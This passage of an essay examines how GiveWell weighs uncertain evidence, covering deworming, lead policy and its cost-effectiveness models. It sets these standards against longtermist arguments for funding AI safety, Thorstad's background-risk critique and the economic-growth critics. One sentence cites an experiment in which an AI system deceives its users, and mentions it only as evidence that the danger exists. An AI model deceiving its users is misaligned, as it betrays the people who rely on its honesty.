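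Karnofsky (2014) argued in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* that if an estimate is so rough that almost any true value could have produced it, it should barely change a donor's mind, even when the prior has fat tails. He also distinguished outcomes from expected values. If a naive investor makes 100 investments, several may make enormous gains, yet each may have been a bad bet at the time. So a history of great charitable successes doesn't show that a donor could have identified them beforehand.

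His reply used medians because very fat tails gave unrealistically high means, but expected value is a mean. He believed the same points held for means but had not built a model to show it. The exact figure of 1.001 therefore shouldn't carry much weight, though the advice to trust rough estimates less still seems sound.

Karnofsky also denied that his argument ruled out charities trying to prevent human extinction. He had long considered reducing global catastrophic risks a promising cause, and he thought a donor who knew the people and issues well enough could be justified in backing a charity with a very small chance of success.

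### Deworming and lead

GiveWell's support for deworming shows how much uncertainty it will accept. The treatment is cheap, but the case for large benefits rests mainly on one randomized trial that began in Kenya in the late 1990s. Many years later, people treated as children were earning more than those in the comparison group. Hassenfeld said on Clearer Thinking that GiveWell had tested the trial's data in many ways and the result held up. He still thought it more likely than not that the programmes GiveWell funded were not having such a big effect.

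According to Salisbury, the trial found a 10% increase in adult income, but GiveWell counts only 13% of that, an increase of about 1.3%. No other study had replicated the result, and it looked too large given the small effects on things like years of schooling. A 1.3% increase has the same expected value as a 13% chance of the full effect and an 87% chance of none. Because the pills cost so little, even this reduced benefit can justify a grant. GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Deworm the World Initiative*, which covers a grant from December 2021, estimates the programme's value at 5 times that of cash in Pakistan and 38 times in Kenya.

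In August 2022 GiveWell removed all four deworming programmes from its top charities. GiveWell's *Changes to our top charity criteria, and a new giving option* explained that top charities now needed a high likelihood of significant impact, which deworming lacked. GiveWell's view of the evidence hadn't changed, and it expected to keep funding deworming through its new All Grants Fund. The current list of four top charities still includes no deworming programme.

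Hassenfeld thought GiveWell had let donors believe that everything it recommended was a safe choice. He described its support for better regulation of lead in poor countries as "definitely a risky philanthropic recommendation", based on an expected value calculation. In 2021, about $190 million, a little over a third of GiveWell's grants, went to causes outside its top charities, including reducing lead exposure.

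For policy grants, GiveWell also has to estimate things it can't measure, such as how much sooner a campaign will get a government to act. Salisbury writes that staff start with a timeframe that seems reasonable, then adjust it after talking to experts and studying what happened in other countries.

### Applying the standard to AI risk

Hassenfeld didn't discuss AI when he gave these reasons, and the application here is not his. An estimate for an AI safety grant could take a similar form to GiveWell's health models, which combine the size of a problem with a programme's cost and effect:

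lives saved per dollar = chance of catastrophe × share of that risk removed per dollar × lives at stake

To take an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance that AI kills all eight billion people, and a $10 million grant reduces that risk by one part in 100,000. The grant would save 4,000 lives in expectation, at $2,500 each, which is cheaper than GiveWell's top charities. If it reduced the risk by only one part in 10 million, each life would cost $250,000. It is hard to think of a study that could show which figure is closer to the truth.

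| Quantity | What researchers can observe | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | What AI systems can do and how they behave in tests | Whether the failures of future systems would lead to a catastrophe |
| Reduction per dollar | What the grant paid for, whether a safety method works in tests, and whether companies adopt it | How much this lowers the risk, and what would have happened without the grant |
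| Value at stake | How many people are alive now | How many people might live in future, and how much weight to give them |

Evidence that a danger exists doesn't show that a grant would reduce it. GiveWell uses one set of data to estimate how many children die of malaria and another to estimate how many of those deaths nets prevent. The first set wouldn't show that nets work, no matter how many deaths it recorded. Similarly, an experiment in which an AI system deceives its users may be a reason to worry, but it doesn't show that a particular research group can solve the problem.

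*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* uses asteroids as an example of an extinction risk that is easier to estimate. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years, so the chance in any century is about one in a million. With ten billion people alive, that comes to 10,000 expected deaths per century. Astronomers ruled out an imminent impact for roughly $100 million, or about $10,000 per expected life. This estimate is optimistic, because finding an asteroid saves nobody unless people can also deflect it. But the frequency of impacts comes from a physical record, which doesn't exist for AI catastrophes.

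In a comment on Karnofsky's 2011 post, Amodei wrote that most of the extreme technological threats people had proposed were poorly understood and relatively far off. He thought donors would learn little from detailed models of these threats until people understood them well enough to act. Researchers can now run experiments on powerful AI systems, which weakens this objection. They can also test whether a safety method changes a system's behaviour, though the method may not work on more capable systems.

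Hassenfeld's point about feedback is harder to answer. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, there is a 95% chance that no catastrophe will happen even if every safety grant fails. A funder can still check intermediate steps, such as whether a method worked in tests and whether AI companies used it. GiveWell once relied on a similar check for the Against Malaria Foundation, which it declined to recommend until the charity began surveying people after handing out nets. The surveys were useful because trials had already shown that nets save lives. An AI safety funder who learns that companies have adopted a method still has to estimate how much that lowers the risk of catastrophe.

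## How longtermists and other critics have replied

Most critics of this scepticism address GiveWell's method or evidence-based giving in general rather than Hassenfeld himself. Some argue that the future is so large that even rough estimates favour protecting it. Others say that nobody has measured most of a bed net's effects either, or that an AI catastrophe is no longer a remote possibility. Still others think GiveWell misses the biggest gains within its own field, because economic growth has done far more than health charities to end poverty. In 2023, Wiblin put this last criticism to Hassenfeld, who accepted part of it.

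### The size of the future

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill accept GiveWell's estimate for bed nets, then about $4,000 per life saved, and use it as a rough ceiling on the good a donor can do in the next century. At that price, $100 saves 0.025 lives. They dispute the assumption that a donor should prefer this benefit to a much larger one that nobody can measure.

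In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% over the coming century, which they consider highly conservative. They estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would avert the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. That lowers the risk by at least one in 100,000, so each $100 lowers it by at least one in a trillion. They multiply this by the expected number of future people to get the expected number of lives saved per $100.

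Their main estimate of that number is 10²⁴, which they reach by assuming some chance that humanity settles space or creates conscious digital minds. Their lowest estimate is 10¹⁴, based on ten billion people per century living on Earth for a million years.

| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
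| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bed nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

In the last column, nets do far better than asteroid detection and slightly better than pandemic preparedness. AI safety does best in every column, but Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide its figures. They consider the asteroid estimate the most robust.

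Greaves and MacAskill reply that a sceptic would need unreasonable numbers to conclude that bed nets are the better use of money. Their example combines the smallest estimate of the future's size with a 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and assumes that $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk. A very low estimate of what money achieves would also be enough on its own. With the same size of future and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, nets would be better if $1 billion removed less than one part in 400,000 of the risk, and this threshold would be even lower for a larger future.

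The weak point is the 1%, because if it is little more than a guess, Karnofsky's 2011 advice would be to move the final estimate most of the way back towards an ordinary charity's. Greaves and MacAskill think their numbers are reasonable even after allowing for considerations nobody has thought of. They add that a donor who distrusts every current project could pay for research into which ones work, or save the money until a good one appears. To reject their argument, a sceptic would then have to be nearly certain that no such project exists or ever will.

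### Letting tiny probabilities decide

Even a donor who accepts the numbers may not want to act on them. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let 1,000 people die. Philosophers call a theory that always favours such gambles "fanatical".

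Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, whose argument Greaves and MacAskill summarise, show why fanaticism is hard to avoid. They start with a guaranteed benefit and change it in small steps. Each step makes success very slightly less likely but the benefit much larger, so each seems to be an improvement. After enough steps, the result is a minute chance of an enormous benefit. Someone who rejects that final gamble has to say that at some step, no increase in the benefit, however large, could make up for a tiny loss of probability.

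Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that the probabilities are small enough to be a problem for decisions made by a whole society. People wear cycle helmets to reduce risks of about one in a million, and $1 billion spent on AI safety would, on their figures, have a one in 100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. For one donor giving $10,000, the chance falls to one in ten billion. They concede that this may be small enough to be a problem, and list fanaticism among the weakest points in their case.

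This dispute doesn't address Hassenfeld's objection, because he doubted that the small chances were real, not that a donor should act on them if they were.

### Thorstad's case that the estimates are inflated

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the longtermists' moral assumptions for the sake of argument but disputes their calculations. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that they often overlook background risk, the other dangers that would remain after a grant reduced one. Saving humanity from a pandemic is worth less if something else is likely to destroy it soon afterwards.

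Suppose the risk of extinction is r in every century. The chance of surviving n centuries is then (1 − r)ⁿ, and the expected number of centuries that humanity survives is close to

(1 − r) / r

Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15% to 20%. If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect to last four more centuries. With ten billion people in each, that makes 40 billion future people, compared with 100 trillion in Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate. At 1% per century, the total is about a trillion.

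Thorstad applies this to a well-known estimate for biosecurity, in which spending $250 billion cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. In one version of the original model, the cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. With a background risk of 20%, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduces the risk only in this century, which Thorstad thinks more realistic, it is $35,000 to $100,000. His benchmark for global health, based on GiveWell's figures, is about $100.

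He doesn't work through an AI example, but his figure of 40 billion people would cut Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety from 100 lives per $100 to 0.04, close to their 0.025 for nets. However, people who think the total risk is high often think AI is a large part of it. Toby Ord puts the total risk at about one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten. With a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe instead of 0.1%, the estimate would be four lives per $100, or $25 per life. Background risk weakens the case for a grant most when the grant addresses a small part of a large total risk, as in the biosecurity example.

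The correction also depends on the risk staying high. If the risk soon fell to almost nothing and stayed there, the future could still be vast. Thorstad doubts that this will happen, but even a 1% chance of reaching the full 100 trillion people would add a trillion to the expected total, 25 times his 40 billion. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* similarly complains that Thorstad pays too little attention to uncertainty about which model is right.

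Settling space has a similar effect. Even with a 20% risk per century, Thorstad's figure for a civilisation that fills the solar system is 4 × 10¹⁹ people. He replies that people may not fill the space available to them. If birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, according to one projection. With his corrections, the very largest estimates therefore depend on claims about space, birth rates and the distant future that are much harder to check than whether a danger exists now.

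### The unmeasured effects of a bed net

Another reply is that GiveWell's charities may be less well understood than they seem. Dickens (2015), in *Are GiveWell Top Charities Too Speculative?*, argues that the indirect effects of distributing nets could be much larger than the direct ones, and that nobody knows whether they are good or bad. For example, saving children may increase the population. That could be good because more people have lives worth living, or bad if it worsens a problem such as climate change.

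In *Evidence, cluelessness, and the long term*, a talk to a student conference, Greaves (2020) made the general argument that people have essentially no evidence about most of what they ought to care about. A trial that follows children for a few years cannot measure the effects on their descendants over centuries. She called this problem "cluelessness" and said she did not know how to solve it.

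This criticism applies to evidence-based giving in general. It concerns the inference from "nets prevent deaths" to "nets make the world better overall", not the trial results. Hassenfeld thinks modelling further effects soon stops being useful. He told Wiblin and Harris that long-run benefits enter GiveWell's calculations mainly through its moral weights, because people already consider them when they judge the value of a higher income. He also took some confidence from the past 50 years, in which large health programmes have greatly reduced mortality.

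That is a reasonable way to run GiveWell, but it doesn't show that the unmeasured effects cancel out. Cluelessness also gives donors no reason to switch to AI safety, whose long-run effects are at least as hard to foresee. Greaves and MacAskill compare today's longtermists with people in the Middle Ages who might have tried to improve the distant future by spreading Christianity, perhaps violently, without any idea that science would matter more. They answer that work on AI safety is still more likely to make AI safer than more dangerous. Thorstad is less confident. He argues that if earlier estimates left out three important factors, there are probably others that nobody has noticed.

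Greaves has said that she bases her own donations on GiveWell's recommendations, but her argument makes it harder to call those charities a safe choice while dismissing AI safety as speculation. Both are uncertain for someone who cares about all the consequences, though the charities have a measured benefit to weigh against the uncertainty.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

In May 2012, the year after his post on rough estimates, Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He thought its account of the danger required too many specific claims to be true at once. He also thought it had neglected "tool" AI, which would give people information to act on, as a map application does, rather than pursue goals of its own. He did not recommend donating to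 the institute.

By 2016 Holden Karnofsky had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. He said he had assumed that AI experts had good reasons for being unconcerned but hadn't bothered to set them out, and that he stopped believing this after getting to know the field. He also thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years. More generally, he had come to put less weight on metrics and quick feedback when judging projects.

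The last of these changes is directly relevant to GiveWell's method, but he did not withdraw his argument for distrusting rough estimates. That argument made an exception for donors who know a field well, and he spent years getting to know this one. Donors who haven't would be relying on his judgement.

Karnofsky also kept defending GiveWell's work. In a 2014 post on GiveWell's blog, he argued that placing enormous value on future generations does not make it clear that donors should focus on global catastrophic risks. He thought donors with those values still had good reason to consider GiveWell's top charities, whose benefits are more certain and may lead to further benefits. In late 2016 he set out a policy of dividing Open Philanthropy's money among several plausible views of what matters most.

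### AI as a present danger

Some people now argue for AI safety without mentioning distant generations. They deny that safety donors are betting on a remote possibility. In 2011, Amodei thought most extreme technological threats were relatively far off. In September 2025, as chief executive of Anthropic, he said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI.

Researchers' estimates in surveys have changed less. Greaves and MacAskill cite a 2018 paper in which the median estimate from 352 AI researchers was a 5% chance of a very bad outcome from human-level AI. AI Impacts surveyed nearly 2,800 researchers in late 2023 and found the same median. These are personal judgements, and the respondents have no record of past AI catastrophes to base them on.

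The probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone matters a great deal to donors who care mainly about people alive now. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 billion would save 80,000 of today's eight billion people in expectation, at $12,500 each, which is more than GiveWell's top charities spend to save a life. This fits the claim in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* that AI safety is unlikely to be a high priority without some concern for future generations. But if the probability is 5%, and $1 billion still removes 1% of it, the cost falls to $250 per life, even counting only people alive today.

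That result depends just as much on the assumed 1% reduction in risk. If $1 billion removed only 0.01% of the risk, each life saved would cost $25,000, even with a 5% chance of catastrophe. Hassenfeld shares the concern about AI, so a higher estimate of the danger doesn't contradict him.

The value of a further grant also changes as a field grows. Greaves and MacAskill made their estimate when Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focused on these risks and spent less than $30 million a year on them. They call this neglect crucial to their argument and say they aren't sure the argument would hold if the world already spent a great deal on the long-term future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney similarly argue that the standard arguments support only a minimal form of longtermism.

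AI could also change the estimates for health programmes, because those estimates depend on what happens to people for decades after a grant. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving programme that expects to spend $10 million to $30 million on work on how societies should prepare for AI's effects on poor countries. One of its suggested topics is whether global health funders need to change their priorities and cost-effectiveness methods.

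### Economic growth

The growth critics share GiveWell's aim of helping people in poor countries. In *Growth and the case against randomista development* (2020), John Halstead and Hauke Hillebrandt criticise effective altruists for concentrating on programmes that researchers can test in randomized trials. GiveWell directed $161 million to charities backed by such trials in 2018. The economist Lant Pritchett has made a similar case. These critics argue that countries such as Britain and China escaped mass poverty mainly by becoming more productive, so donors should look for ways to improve economic policy.

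Their most striking example is China, whose faster growth after 1977 they value at $14 trillion. They put the cost of the world's economists at $6 billion, or $300 billion over 50 years if that figure is annual. If economists had raised the chance of China's policy change by only four percentage points, the expected gain would be $560 billion. Like the case for AI safety, the argument depends on multiplying a small, unmeasured influence by an enormous benefit, though China's growth has already happened.

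Hassenfeld told Wiblin and Harris that he wasn't sure what to make of this comparison. One could say much the same about basic discoveries in medicine, and a donor would still have to decide what to fund next. But he conceded that GiveWell had not spent enough time on growth, given its potential importance. Staff had spoken to Pritchett several times and looked for organisations to support, but found none that made them optimistic. He said an ideal GiveWell would have spent a year on the question or paid Halstead and Hillebrandt to investigate it.

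Hassenfeld mainly doubted whether experts agree on what poor countries should do. He also pointed out that the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and many think tanks already work on growth, and worried that outsiders could do harm by pushing a country towards the wrong policy. Wiblin suggested that donors could at least help prevent obvious disasters such as hyperinflation. Hassenfeld replied that governments that ignore well-known advice are probably the hardest to influence, because their leaders may not have the population's interests at heart.

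Since then GiveWell has expanded its work on incomes, mostly at the level of households and villages. GiveWell (2025) announced up to $10 million for such programmes over a year, less than 3% of what it granted in 2024. When it assesses these programmes, GiveWell gives income gains twice their usual weight, so it values saving a life about 50 times as much as doubling someone's income for a year, instead of 100 times.

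Salisbury, who leads this work, described it to Hassenfeld in May 2026 on the GiveWell podcast episode *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*. In a Malawi pilot, shopkeepers receive money a few months before their customers do, so they can stock up and prices are less likely to rise. Another pilot combines cash with new footbridges, after a trial in Rwanda found that bridges raised nearby consumption by about 6%. GiveWell is also considering help for governments that run their own anti-poverty programmes, which Hassenfeld placed among the options with "less evidence". None of these projects is the year-long study of national growth that he described in 2023.

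Coefficient Giving has gone further. In *Economic Growth in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, Latham-Proença and Kim (2024) announced plans for a growth programme, which now has its own fund. They argued that a private funder could add to the work of much larger institutions. The average World Bank project was about $90 million and took 19 months to approve, while most grants from Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, were between $50,000 and $5 million and typically took about a month. Coefficient Giving now cites the growth fund as an example of its success in finding more cost-effective opportunities. Its speed and flexibility answer Hassenfeld's point about neglect well, but they don't resolve his main doubt, which was about what to advise a government to do.
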